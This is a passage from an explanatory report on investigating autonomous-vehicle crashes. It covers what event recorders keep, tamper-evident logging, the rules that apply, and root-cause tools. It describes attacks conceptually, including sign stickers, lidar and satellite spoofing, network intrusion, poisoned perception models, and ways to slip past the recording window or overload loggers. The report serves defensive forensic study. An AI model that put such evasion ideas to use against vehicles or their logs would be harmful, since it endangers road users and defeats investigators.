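In practice, the data will still matter for liability. Chen and Hynd write that in Great Britain, a DSSAD record that the ADS was in control would establish that the authorised company, not the person on board, was legally liable. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supported the global regulation but worried about this use of the data. It told NHTSA that DSSAD data, safety documents and incident reports would together form an extensive body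 of evidence, which American courts could order companies to hand over. It asked for legal protections, including limits on the use of internal safety analyses as admissions. Carmakers have a reason to prefer short recordings if they expect the data to be used against them.

### What the company keeps

An ADS handles much more data than either recorder saves, and the company largely decides what happens to the rest. In the Austin school-bus case, the NTSB could quote the question the robotaxi sent and the remote agent's reply. An EDR would not have recorded that exchange, and a DSSAD that recorded only changes of control would have shown an ADS driving normally.

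Company logs may also hold raw lidar points, the list of objects that perception passed to the planner, the software version, and a record of every remote connection. One company might store all of this for every drive, while another might store only one camera frame per second. The van driver's expert doesn't know what data the company has, and so may not know what to ask for.

The DSSAD can also be hard to distinguish from the company's own storage. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises provisions that allow DSSAD data to be stored on or off the vehicle, as long as it is readily available through an interface that follows a public standard. The provisions also require the car to show on its own display when somebody switched the automated feature on or off.

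Storing data outside the car protects it if the battery catches fire. In February 2026 the expert group on recorders had still not decided whether to require fire-resistant storage, and a Dutch proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs includes survival in post-crash fires as a topic for further work on EDRs. But external storage leaves the data with a company that may be held responsible for the crash.

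### Four attacks on the same robotaxi

Suppose the robotaxi has an EDR and a DSSAD that meets the new UN rules, and the company releases only the data from these two recorders. The DSSAD would record a severe failure only if the car had detected one, which is unlikely for most of the attacks described earlier.

**An altered sign.** The EDR would show the robotaxi crossing the junction at a steady speed, as it would for any missed stop sign. The DSSAD would show that the ADS was driving, and its images would probably include the sign. Whether they showed the stickers would depend on the resolution. If a camera covers 120 degrees in an image 3,840 pixels wide, a 10-centimetre sticker 40 metres away is about 5 pixels wide. If the recorder shrinks the image to a quarter of its width to save space, the sticker is about 1 pixel wide and practically invisible. At 10 metres it would be about 5 pixels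 wide even in the shrunken image, so the last frames before the sign are the most likely to show it.

Even a perfect image wouldn't show how the software classified the sign. If the list of detected objects covered vehicles and people but not signs, the investigator couldn't tell whether the software had detected a speed-limit sign or no sign. She would need the company to give her the perception software's output, or the exact version of the model to rerun on the image.

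If a spoofed lidar signal made the robotaxi brake for a vehicle that wasn't there, and a real car then hit it from behind, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) could show the error. Its list of objects would include the fake vehicle, while its images would show an empty road. But the investigator would need the raw lidar data to tell a laser attack from a reflection or a faulty sensor, and that data may be gone.

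If nobody hit the robotaxi, the detailed recording might never have started. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an additional trigger based on the time left before a collision, and the groups representing manufacturers and suppliers submitted their own position on it. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists both papers. Such a trigger would probably start the recording in response to the fake vehicle, because the software would calculate that a collision was close. It would not start the recording for a real van that an attacker had hidden from the sensors, because the software can't calculate the time to a collision with an object it hasn't detected.

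A slow attack could also begin before the recording does. A spoofer who shifted the robotaxi's satellite-derived position by 10 centimetres a second would need 100 seconds to move it by 10 metres. A recording of the last 7 seconds would show only 70 centimetres of that shift, which might look like an ordinary positioning error.

In a network intrusion, the recorded evidence depends on which messages the intruder changed. If the planner issued a stop command and the intruder removed it before it reached the brakes, a recording of both the plan and the robotaxi's motion would reveal the conflict. Chen and Hynd built their framework partly to find inconsistencies between what the ADS planned and what the vehicle did. However, a broken brake controller could produce the same conflict.

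If the intruder instead deleted the van from the list of objects before the list reached the planner, the plan and the motion would agree. Only the images would contradict the list, and the mismatch would look like an ordinary perception failure. The internal network traffic and connection records, which could reveal the intruder, would be missing. An intruder with that much access might also have altered the recordings.

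**A poisoned model.** In the "SHOP" sign scenario, the DSSAD would show an ADS working normally and a stop sign that somebody had changed, just as it would after a sticker attack on an unpoisoned model. No recorder in the car contains the training data, but if the logs identify the software version, the investigator can at least ask for the right model and the data used to train it. The EDR's required data don't include the software version, so she would have to get it from the DSSAD or the company.

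### Why cars do not keep everything

Raw camera data takes up a lot of space. A camera with 8 megapixels and 12 bits per pixel produces 12 megabytes per image. At 30 images a second, that is 360 megabytes a second, or about 5 gigabytes over the 14 seconds around a crash. A robotaxi with 29 such cameras would produce about 146 gigabytes in those 14 seconds, before counting lidar and radar. These figures are assumed, but they are not unusually high.

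Storing 146 gigabytes after a serious crash is feasible, but the same cameras would produce more than 37,000 gigabytes an hour, which is too much to store continuously. Most of the recording would show nothing of interest, and the company would have to pay to store it in every car, every day.

Compressing the data to a fiftieth of its size would reduce the 14 seconds to less than 3 gigabytes. But compression discards some fine detail, and some adversarial inputs consist of fine detail. An investigator who runs a compressed image through the model may get a different answer from the car's and not know whether the attack or the compression is responsible. A sensible compromise would be to keep compressed video of long periods and the original data from the few seconds around each trigger.

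The choice of trigger therefore matters, because one that is too sensitive fills the memory with records of potholes and hard stops at traffic lights. GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) summarises a paper in which the manufacturers' and suppliers' groups argued that sudden deceleration was too sensitive a trigger for data that has to be stored for several months. They preferred a detected collision, along with a trigger linked to the restraints or a new independent one. That is reasonable for crash research, but it would miss an attack that caused a hard stop without a collision, and a careful attacker might test a method that way.

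Privacy is the other reason to delete data. Outside cameras film pedestrians who never agreed to it, and a log of locations shows where a passenger lives, works and sees a doctor. Cabin video is even more intrusive. Cars that hand control back to a driver may also track the driver's gaze. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points to biometric privacy laws in Illinois and Texas that could affect whether companies may store such data. The same data could show whether the driver was ready to take over when an attack began.

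This kind of evidence can disappear within months. After a burglary in San Francisco in January 2026, police filed a warrant in April, but Waymo's interior video had already been deleted. The deletion also protected the privacy of passengers who had nothing to do with the burglary, so it would be hard to justify keeping all cabin video for a year in case the police want some of it.

Three months is a short time in an investigation of a suspected attack, because police may treat the stop-sign crash as an ordinary traffic accident until a second robotaxi runs the same sign or a researcher publishes a new attack that would explain it. The investigator can reduce the risk of losing evidence by asking the company within days to preserve the original images, the perception output, the software version and the connection logs. She should also ask for data from other cars in the fleet that passed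 the sign that week, because no crash triggered their recorders to save it.

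## How can a record be trusted if the vehicle itself was broken into?

Even if the company preserves everything the investigator asked for, a log that shows no remote connection to the robotaxi does not prove that nobody connected. An intruder who could delete a stop sign from the car's list of objects might also have deleted the log entry for the connection, and so might an employee with access to the company's servers. The list of threats in UN Regulation No. 155 on vehicle cybersecurity, as published on EUR-Lex, includes unauthorised deletion or manipulation of event logs, falsified driving data, and staff who abuse their access to servers.

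A tamper-evident log is a record designed to let an auditor detect later changes, though it doesn't necessarily prevent them. Engineers build one from several cryptographic parts, each giving a different kind of protection.

### Five entries in a chain

A hash function turns data of any length into a short number, called a hash. With a good function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same hash. In a hash chain, each hash also depends on the previous one:

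hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, mᵢ, tᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the message in entry *i* and tᵢ is its time. The table uses a toy function that readers can check by hand. It multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the message's code and the time, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0.

| Entry | Time (s) | Message | Code | Original hash | Hash after a change to entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ADS is driving | 412 | 413 | 413 |
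| 2 | 2 | Stop sign detected | 538 | 821 | 821 |
| 3 | 3 | Remote connection opened | 871 | 251 | 680 |
| 4 | 4 | No sign in object list | 205 | 496 | 369 |
| 5 | 5 | Car enters junction | 764 | 121 | 422 |

For entry 3, the sum is 37 × 821 + 871 + 3 = 31,251, so the hash is 251. Suppose an intruder changes the message to "No connection", with code 300. The sum becomes 30,680, so the hash should be 680, but the log still contains 251. If the intruder corrects it to 680, the hash in entry 4 is wrong, because it was calculated from 251, and correcting entry 4 makes entry 5 wrong in turn.

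However, the intruder can recalculate the hashes through to the end of the log, because the calculation needs no secret. A log with the new hashes 680, 369 and 422 is as consistent as the original. The intruder could also delete entries 3 to 5, leaving a consistent log of two entries. The chain alone therefore shows only that the entries match the last hash. An auditor with a trustworthy copy of the original last hash, 121, would notice either change.

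(The toy function has a weakness that SHA-256 doesn't. Code 870 at second 4 gives the same hash as code 871 at second 3.)

### Keys that the car erases

A secret key stops outsiders from recalculating the chain. The car can use the key to compute a tag for each entry, called a message authentication code, and an auditor with the same key can check it. Or the car can add a digital signature using a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

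But a permanent key stops being useful once an intruder copies it from the car's memory. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed replacing the key after every entry. The machine hashes the current key to get the next one and then erases the old one:

Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

Calculating key A₃ from A₄ would require reversing the hash function. A trusted party outside the machine knows the first key and can calculate all the others to check the log.

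If the intruder takes control of the robotaxi just after it has written entry 3 and erased A₃, only A₄ is left to steal. The intruder can write anything as entries 4 and 5 but can't make a valid tag for an altered entry 3. An intruder who arrives before the erasure also gets the key to the latest entry. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) assumes a short gap between the moment a computer logs an attack and the moment the attacker gains full control. The gap is long enough to sign the entry immediately, but too short to queue it for another program to sign.

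Erased keys don't fully solve the problem of a missing end, because the remaining entries still have valid tags. One remedy is a running tag that covers the whole log so far. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) gives the formula

hᵢ₊₁ = HMAC(kᵢ₊₁; mᵢ₊₁, hᵢ)

where HMAC is a standard way to compute a tag and kᵢ₊₁ is the key for that entry. The machine erases hᵢ afterwards. An intruder who deleted entries 3 to 5 would need the running tag from after entry 2, which no longer exists. According to Zhao and colleagues, an earlier system called KennyLoggings left itself open to this attack by storing old tags unencrypted beside the log. Their own system, Nitro, encrypts the tags it stores.

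The 2019 paper also warns that attackers can exploit a system crash to cut off the end of a log. This is a problem for cars because a collision can cut the power, and a few missing entries would then look normal.

### A copy outside the car

The car can also send its latest hash to somebody else. If an insurer's server had received 121 from the robotaxi, and an intruder or the manufacturer later altered or deleted one of the five entries, the record would no longer match the insurer's hash. Sending a 32-byte hash every second adds up to only about 2.8 megabytes a day, less than a quarter of the size of one raw image from the camera in the previous section.

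Schneier and Kelsey describe the frequency of contact as a trade-off. If somebody is likely to take over the machine once a minute, it should send out its log entries at least once or twice a minute. With a fast, reliable and secure connection, it could send every entry as it was created and wouldn't need the rest of the scheme. Cars need the scheme because they lose their connection in tunnels and car parks. An intruder who blocked the connection might leave a gap that looked like one caused by a tunnel.

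Machines can also store one another's hashes. *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2024 review, describes a related scheme by Liu and colleagues. In this scheme, a car uploads its EDR data to a cloud server and the manufacturer's server, and sends a nearby vehicle evidence that the data was stored. This does little to protect the van driver from the robotaxi company if the nearby vehicle belongs to the same company.

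| Part of the log | What a successful check proves | What could still have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | The entries match the last hash | Somebody recalculated the chain or cut off its end |
| Tag or signature with a permanent key | Somebody with the key approved the entries | An intruder copied the key and rewrote everything |
| Keys replaced and erased | Nobody who broke in later altered the earlier entries | The intruder wrote false entries after the break-in, or cut off the end if there was no running tag |
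| Latest hash held outside | The log up to that hash existed when the outsider received it, and has not changed since | The entries were false from the start, or somebody changed later ones |

### False entries with valid signatures

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that no cryptographic method protects entries that a machine writes after an attacker has taken control of it. Kelsey repeated in a 2006 message that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them (reproduced by Travis H., 2006, in *Interesting bit of a quote*).

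In the five-entry log, the investigator could therefore trust the entry about the remote connection if it was written before the takeover. The entry "No sign in object list" might be true, or the intruder might have forged it. The signatures look equally valid before and after the takeover, so she has to find out when it happened. The mobile operator's connection record might help.

Cryptography can't stop an intruder from deleting the log. Preventing deletion requires storage that a computer can write to but not erase, such as the writable CD-ROM or paper printout that Schneier and Kelsey suggest.

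An attacker can fool a sensor without breaking into the vehicle. If someone uses a laser to fake another vehicle, an uncompromised computer will log the false detection, sign the entry and add it to the chain, and the record will pass every check. The signature confirms what the software reported but does not prove that the other vehicle was there. An investigator can still use the record to rule out later editing and concentrate on the sensors.

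### Who holds the keys

In *Automotive HSMs*, Medam and Bruce (2026) describe hardware security modules as an important component of the main chips in cars. These modules store keys and do cryptographic calculations separately from the rest of the chip. They also support secure boot, in which a computer checks that its software is genuine before running it.

If the signing key never leaves the module, an intruder can't copy it. But the module may sign whatever the car's computer sends it, including an intruder's false entries. Secure boot may not help either, because the intruder may take over a genuine program after it has started.

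*Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) proposes a module that stores a long random key and destroys part of it with each entry. The design assumes that nobody can extract the secrets from the module. Separate security chips are another option, but *Embedded Platform Patterns for Distributed and Secure Logging* (2023) describes them as more complex to incorporate and much more expensive than a security engine built into the main chip.

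Good hardware doesn't determine who knows the first key. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the trusted party can calculate every later key from it and so could forge the whole log. If the manufacturer is the trusted party, the log protects it from intruders, but the van driver can't rely on the log in a dispute with the manufacturer.

Digital signatures are better because the van driver's expert can check them without being able to forge them. *BAF and FI-BAF* (Yavuz, Ning and Reiter, 2012) presents publicly verifiable logs for devices with limited resources. *Accountability of Things* (2023) objects that BAF takes a lot of computation to verify and doesn't let an auditor check individual entries, which would be a problem in a dispute about one second of driving. A manufacturer that generated the private key may also have kept a copy. The record would be more convincing if the module generated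 its own key under independent supervision and a body with no stake in the crash received the hashes.

Key custody can also protect privacy. Schneier and Kelsey encrypt each entry with its own key, so the trusted party can release the keys to some types of entry and withhold others. The police could read the robotaxi's camera entries from the crash without learning where its earlier passengers went. They couldn't alter anything they read.

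### What time was it?

A hash chain fixes the order of the entries, but their times come from the car's own clock. An intruder might change the clock, and so might someone who sends false satellite signals, if the car sets its clock by satellite. A 3-second error could make a remote agent's instruction appear to arrive after the car entered the junction when it came before.

An outside server can help establish when the car wrote a log entry. Suppose the server sends the robotaxi a random number at 14:03:10, the car adds the number to its log, and the server receives a new hash at 14:03:20. The car must have written any entry between the number and the hash during those 10 seconds, whatever its clock showed, because nobody could have known the number earlier. However, a compromised computer may have waited before recording an event, so the event may have happened before those 10 seconds.

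### What it costs

Little measured evidence comes from vehicles. In *In-vehicle data recording, storage and access management in autonomous vehicles*, Veitas and Delaere (2018) proposed a prototype recorder and urged manufacturers and security researchers to help develop it. *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* describes T-Box, a system that monitors the vehicle's network and stores the data in blocks in real time. The paper criticises T-Box's treatment of privacy and gives no figures for the system's cost.

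Zhao and colleagues provide measurements from general-purpose computers. They report that KennyLoggings, which tags every entry, increases storage by 5% and running time by 40%. In their own tests, another system, QuickLog2, used between 15.9% and 895.1% as much processor time as the program it was monitoring. Their own system, Nitro, performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems in stress tests and 2 to 10 times better in realistic ones. Because the team was testing its own system and a car's computer has a different workload, these figures give only a rough idea of what to expect in a robotaxi.

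More worryingly, the other systems lost 31% to 98% of their entries under heavy load, while Nitro lost almost none. If a system drops entries before signing them, the remaining log can still pass every check. An intruder could therefore hide something by overloading the logger, without changing any stored entries. A signed count of dropped entries would at least show that entries were missing.

*Fast or Accurate?* (2022) argues that a complete log is hard to guarantee because logging competes with driving for computing resources. Images make this worse. If one processor core can hash 500 megabytes a second, hashing the raw output of the previous section's 29 cameras, at 360 megabytes a second each, would keep about 21 cores busy. Compressing the video to a fiftieth of its size first would reduce the hashing work to less than half of one core. Dedicated hashing hardware would reduce the load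 further.

### What a blockchain adds

A blockchain is a hash chain copied across several parties, who follow a rule for agreeing on new entries. Bitcoin's rule makes computers compete to solve a puzzle, which usually takes about 10 minutes and would be far too slow after a crash. *Blockchain-inspired Event Recording System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Meamari and Shen, 2018) replaces the puzzle with votes by nearby cars.

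In this design, a crashed car sends a short-range radio request to the vehicles around it. The crashed car and these witnesses then broadcast their locations, times, recorder data and hashes over the mobile network. Other cars served by the same mobile mast act as verifiers and check that the data match the hashes. If enough of them agree, for example three out of four, the lead verifier creates a block and sends it to the motor vehicle authority for permanent storage.

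The witnesses are the most useful part. In the paper's example, a car reports its speed as 20 mph but three witnesses report that it was going faster, which suggests its speed sensor was faulty. But a regulator could collect signed reports from witnesses without a blockchain. The verifiers are less useful because they only check that the data match their hashes, so false data with a correct hash would pass.

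Voting also depends on the verifiers being independent. If an attacker controlled 10% of the cars and the system picked four verifiers at random, the attacker would have about a 0.4% chance of controlling at least three of them. If a malicious update had reached 60% of the cars in the city, that chance would be about 48%. Guo and colleagues suggest choosing verifiers by reputation instead, but cars with good reputations may all have installed the same update.

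On an empty road, the design falls back on the crashed cars' own EDRs. The paper contains no measurements and leaves testing to future work.

For most crashes, I think a signed copy held by an independent third party would work as well as a blockchain. It would reveal later changes just as well, with fewer messages and less personal data sent to strangers' cars. A blockchain would be more useful if manufacturers, insurers and regulators couldn't agree on who should hold the copy, or feared that the holder would secretly replace it. Even then, they could each keep the latest hash instead. Guo and colleagues' design still leaves the permanent record with one authority.

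### What the rules require

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/545* (2022) requires manufacturers to protect EDR data in cars and vans against manipulation by complying with UN Regulation No. 155. They must also protect the recorder's software updates, but only to "reasonably prevent" compromised or invalid ones. The rules have applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new cars and vans since July 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/2220* (2024) has applied the same protections to buses and lorries since 7 January 2026.

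Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to use cryptographic modules that follow consensus standards, or to justify using others. It also requires them to provide "data forensic capability" for analysing attempted or successful cyberattacks, but the paragraph on this capability doesn't specify which data to keep or for how long. Two manufacturers could therefore give an investigator very different amounts of evidence and both claim to comply.

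The EU rules for cars and vans also prohibit access to EDR data over wireless connections, or through any interface that people can reach without unlocking the vehicle or using tools. This makes remote theft of the data harder, but seems to rule out sending a full copy to a cloud server after a crash. Sending only a hash would keep the crash data in the car, but the regulation doesn't mention that option. At roadworthiness tests, inspectors must be able to check the recorder's software if the vehicle's technical characteristics allow it and the necessary data are available. This check might expose altered software, but wouldn't necessarily reveal changes to an old recording.

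The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, warns in Recommendation X.1380, *Security guidelines for cloud-based event data recorders in automotive environments* (2023), that data stored only in the vehicle may be lost or destroyed. The recommendation covers cloud storage for both EDRs and DSSADs. According to its table of contents, its security requirements cover secure boot, log, communication, access and update. It also has guidance on separating cloud storage. Because X.1380 is a recommendation, manufacturers don't have to follow it unless a law or contract requires them to.

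Chen and Hynd include preventing tampering among the principles for handling DSSAD data. An investigator can't judge from a principle how well a particular recorder would withstand an intruder, and there seems to be little public evidence from attempts to break into one. *Block4Forensic* (2018), a proposal for a vehicle blockchain, describes EDR storage as tamper-proof. Guo and colleagues wrote in the same year that people may hack EDRs to avoid liability, but cited no case of it. An investigator who relies on a recorder should therefore ask the manufacturer whether independent testers have tried to alter its data and, if so, what happened.

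## How do investigators find the cause of a wrong decision?

An investigator with records she can trust still has to work out why the robotaxi drove past the stop sign. She secures the records, aligns their timestamps, builds a timeline and identifies the software that was driving. She can then test possible causes by replaying the data, changing one factor at a time and comparing the robotaxi with other cars that passed the same sign. The first steps are more urgent than the simulations, which she can rerun later, because the car may overwrite data she hasn't saved.

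### Why cars are harder to examine than computers

Digital forensics is the recovery and interpretation of electronic data as evidence. Mayer (2026), in *The Role of Vehicles in Digital Forensic Investigations*, reviews vehicle forensics and finds it less mature than forensics for computers, phones and cloud services. He derives eight characteristics of vehicles that affect an investigation, most of which make it harder.

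Cars record most of their data for control, diagnosis or warranty claims, so a log may lack details that an investigator needs. Few standard formats exist either. Investigators usually know how the files on a laptop's disk are organised, but a message from a car's internal network may be a row of bytes that only the manufacturer can translate into a speed or a steering angle. The data are also scattered. Mayer found 96 network addresses inside one Tesla Model X, and further evidence may be on phones, the manufacturer's servers and charging stations.

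A computer removed from a car may not start without the sensors, keys and other computers it normally works with. Examining a running car can be dangerous, and the car may be locked or in a private garage, or its data may be encrypted. Several people may use the same car, so a paired phone doesn't prove who was driving.

An investigator can check the vehicle's recorded motion against physics. If a log shows a robotaxi slowing from 50 km/h to a standstill in 0.2 seconds without hitting anything, the deceleration would be about seven times gravity. No brakes can produce that, so either the log or the clock is wrong.

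Mayer's framework comes from the literature and a few illustrations. He did not test whether investigators who follow it find more causes.

### Securing the data

Mayer treats the choice of what to collect as a trade-off. In his notation, the investigator picks the set of sources with the largest total of

wᵢ × I(dᵢ; e)

where I(dᵢ; e) is how much the data from source *i* should reveal about incident *e*, and wᵢ is a weight that she chooses and justifies. She has to stay within limits on danger, on legal authority and privacy, on how much her work changes the source, and on the time before the data disappear. Mayer doesn't expect anyone to calculate a perfect answer. The formula is mainly a reminder to write down why one source came before another.

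Investigators should probably collect the robotaxi's raw camera data first, since they may reveal the most and be lost the soonest. The event data recorder can wait if it locked its memory when the airbag fired. On the same day, investigators should ask the company to preserve its logs, and someone should photograph and remove the sign.

Disconnecting the car from the mobile network prevents remote deletion, but may also interrupt an upload that would have become the only surviving copy. Mayer advises investigators to document the state of the connection, what they did to it and when. Starting the car's computers is also risky, because they may install updates or overwrite old files. Before starting them, a specialist should make a forensic copy, which duplicates everything in the storage, including files marked for deletion.

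### Putting events in order

Each source has its own clock. Suppose the robotaxi's log records the collision at 14:03:27.4, while a camera at the junction shows it at 14:03:24.9. The car's clock is 2.5 seconds ahead of the camera's, so the investigator subtracts that amount from every timestamp in the car's log. The mobile operator's clock matches the camera's.

| Event | Source | Time on its own clock | Corrected time |
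|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign disappears from the object list | Car | 14:03:22.1 | 14:03:19.6 |
| Remote connection opens | Mobile operator | 14:03:20.0 | 14:03:20.0 |
| Car enters the junction | Car | 14:03:26.3 | 14:03:23.8 |
| Collision | Car | 14:03:27.4 | 14:03:24.9 |

Before the correction, the sign seems to disappear 2.1 seconds after somebody connected to the car, which suggests an intruder caused it. After the correction, the sign disappears 0.4 seconds before the connection opened, so that connection can't be the cause.

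But if each corrected time could be wrong by 0.3 seconds, the investigator can't tell which event came first. Mayer recommends comparing independent clocks and reporting the remaining uncertainty. If the car also logged the connection, the investigator can compare both events on the car's clock and avoid the correction.

The timeline should also cover what each module reported and what the car physically did. Investigators could add a stored history of the car's own explanations, though these can be wrong. *Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) suggests using such a history for an imagined crash.

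### Replaying the decision

The investigator next needs the exact model that was controlling the vehicle, its settings and the camera calibration. Mayer's list of things to preserve includes software versions, signatures, calibration identifiers, update logs and the manufacturer's own records. Before running any tests, the investigator should compare the model with the approved release, as she would after a tampered update.

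The investigator can then feed the stored sensor data to the model and compare the result with the log. If the model misreads the sign again, the image and the model are enough to explain the error, and she can concentrate on the stickers, the light and the training. If the model now recognises the sign but the log doesn't record one, she may have the wrong model or an altered image, somebody may have changed the perception output inside the car, or the hardware may have been faulty. Tiny differences between the scores, such as 0.58 and 0.57, may only mean that she used a different processor.

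To find out which factor mattered, an investigator changes one and keeps the rest the same. Feng and colleagues point out that two simulation runs with identical settings can differ. One run of each version would therefore show very little, so the investigator has to repeat each many times. If the simulated car misses a road sign in 46 of 50 runs with stickers on the sign and in 3 of 50 without them, the stickers made a difference in the simulation.

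The investigator can check the simulation against records from other cars. Suppose 60 cars with the same model version passed the sign that week, 40 before the stickers appeared and 20 afterwards. If none of the 40 missed the sign and 7 of the 20 did, the stickers are the likely cause. But if all 7 misses happened between four and five in the afternoon, low sun could be the cause, and she would want to know how many of the earlier 40 cars passed at that hour.

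### ROCAS: changing the scene, then the software

Doing all this by hand is slow. Baidu's Apollo, for example, has 1,114 adjustable settings. ROCAS, the tool that Feng and colleagues used to analyse the red truck and the braking threshold, automates the work by searching in a simulator for an object that triggered the crash and a setting that allowed it.

In one type of accident, Apollo hits a slow-moving car at a junction. ROCAS handles it in four steps.

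1. **Replay.** ROCAS recreates up to 30 seconds before the crash from the recorded positions of the vehicles, and checks that the crash happens again.
2. **Change the scene.** It leaves Apollo's settings alone and alters things like the speed, position or colour of other vehicles, the traffic lights and the weather. It searches for the smallest change that prevents the crash, starting with objects close to the car and in front of it. Here, raising the other car's speed from 0.98 to 1.2 metres per second was enough.
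3. **Find the module.** It compares the messages between Apollo's modules in the crash with those in the similar run without a crash, and picks the module where the difference that led to the crash began.
4. **Change the settings.** It restores the original scene and searches for the smallest change to that module's settings that prevents the crash. Apollo treated anything slower than 0.99 metres per second as stationary. Lowering this threshold to 0.50 solved the problem.

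The car was moving just slowly enough for Apollo to treat it as parked. In steps 2 and 4, ROCAS also requires the drive to stay nearly the same until shortly before the crash. Otherwise it could prevent every collision simply by keeping the self-driving car still.

The third step uses a score called the message difference ratio. Two single values score 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, and a group of values gets the average of its members' scores. Suppose a planning message contains a lane number and a list of four path points. If the lane numbers match and two of the four points differ, the list scores 0.5, and the whole message scores (0 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.25.

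Messages always differ a little, so ROCAS looks for the moment when the score changes sharply. In the example, this happened at 7.1 seconds for control, 7.0 for planning and 4.5 for prediction. ROCAS works backwards from control and follows a link only if the earlier change came within 3 seconds of the later one. It therefore ignored a change at 1.5 seconds in the chassis-state messages and chose prediction, which left 183 settings to search.

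### How well does ROCAS work?

The team collected 184 simulated accidents from earlier research and kept the 144 that were severe and that somebody could provoke by arranging the surroundings. They sorted these into 12 types, and ROCAS found a responsible setting for 10 of them. The other two types were collisions from the side or rear, and crashes into kerbs or vegetation when the software had no workable route. In both, no setting was responsible because the software lacked a necessary function.

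The paper doesn't give a success rate for individual cases. The ten successful types contain 137 of the 144 cases, or 95%, but three types account for 116. Good results on those three would make the overall figure high almost regardless of the other types.

Feng and colleagues found no existing tool that they could apply directly to self-driving cars, so they compared ROCAS with a search through the settings of every module. That search found nothing in 12 hours. The result shows that narrowing the search is worthwhile, but it doesn't show how ROCAS compares with an experienced engineer. The reported 85.8% reduction in the number of settings is an unweighted average across Apollo's four main modules. The reduction is about 80% for planning, the module most often responsible.

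Changing a setting may also prevent a crash that the setting didn't cause. In one accident, a truck drifted sideways on a wet road and Apollo hit it. ROCAS found that a wider safety margin, 1.0 instead of 0.1, would have prevented the collision. This led the researchers to the right area, but they had to read the code to find the mistake. Apollo had calculated the truck's angle from its path, which gives the wrong angle when a truck skids. With the true angle, the car stopped in time.

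ROCAS needs a crash that a simulator can reproduce and a modular system whose messages it can compare. With an end-to-end model, it can identify the object that triggered the crash, but not a module or setting.

The tests also provide little evidence about how ROCAS handles attacks. Some cases came from earlier research on attacks that block a car with ordinary objects, such as two parked vehicles that Apollo wrongly treats as blocking its way. ROCAS would give the same answer whether or not somebody had parked them there to block the car. None of the cases involved false sensor signals, an intruder in the network or a poisoned model. Road signs aren't on the published list of things ROCAS can change, and the simulator would draw a clean stop sign unless somebody added the stickers.

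### Working from one recording

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* presents a method for investigating failures of Volvo's driverless heavy vehicles. The method starts with a worker's short report and the recording from one vehicle, and it doesn't need a simulation.

The system first finds the last moment when the truck was working normally and the first error, then condenses gigabytes of data into a short timeline. Several AI agents, all running the same language model, investigate in parallel. One builds a fault tree, which breaks the failure down into conditions that could have produced it. Another traces the failure through the program code. If the worker's report contains a guess about the cause, only one agent receives that guess, so that a wrong one can't mislead the others. The system then merges similar explanations and ranks them, giving extra weight to those that several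 agents reached independently.

The team tested the method on 12 past incidents with known fixes and compared it with a single agent that had the same model and tools. The table shows the number of incidents in which each one identified code that the engineers later changed.

| Level of detail | Several agents: first answer | Several agents: top three | Single agent: first answer | Single agent: top three |
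|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module | 9 | 11 | 6 | 9 |
| File | 8 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Function | 5 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The median cost per incident was $8.69, versus $0.94 for the single agent. Both are trivial compared with the cost of an engineer's time, but a lead of two or three incidents out of 12 could be luck.

Finding the right file is also easier than explaining the failure. Two engineers who knew the fixes judged the top three explanations for each incident. One accepted at least one explanation in 9 incidents, the other in only 4. Since experts can disagree this much even when they know the fix, a court should be cautious about an explanation that one expert calls correct.

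In one incident, a truck stopped at the edge of a drop, and in some repeated runs it drove onto it. The truck had briefly exceeded a speed threshold, which switched off its search for dangerous terrain and kept it from detecting the edge. The worker blamed the speed control, and all three of the single agent's explanations followed that guess. The group of agents found the real cause but ranked it third, partly because only one agent had found it. The group could also rank an unusual attack too low if most of its agents blamed a familiar kind of bug.

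All 12 incidents were software defects, so this method is untested on attacks too. It uses one vehicle's recording, so it can't compare the truck with others at the same place. The timeline may also fail to show a missing message or a false value within the normal range, which are the traces a careful intruder would try to leave.

### Back to the training data

If the replayed model fails to recognise a sign that people can read easily, the cause may lie in its training data, as in the "SHOP" scenario. Investigators could test this by removing a group of suspicious images, retraining the model and checking whether it now recognises the sign, but retraining a large model for every such group would take far too long.

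Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) describe a faster way in *Poison Forensics*. They group the training examples by their effect on the model's parameters, then approximate what the model would have learned without a given group. If the error remains, they rule that group out. They repeat the process with smaller groups until only the suspected examples are left. Across six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, at least 98.4% of the examples they flagged were poisoned, and they found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples.

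If an attacker had planted 500 images, a method with those rates would find 484 of them and wrongly flag about 8 others. That would be enough to show an investigator where the images came from. But the researchers didn't test the method on driving, and it needs the full training data, which only the manufacturer or its supplier may have. It also identifies influential images but not motives, so a contractor's careless labelling could produce a similar result.

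### Uber: a label that kept changing

Real inquiries show how much depends on the company that holds the data. None of the three below is known to involve an attack.

The 2018 Uber crash is the best example of a detailed reconstruction. The NTSB used Uber's logs of how the software had classified the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle, to work out what happened in the last 5.6 seconds before impact. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily across the road. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it classified her as a bicycle in the car's path. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because false alarms were common.

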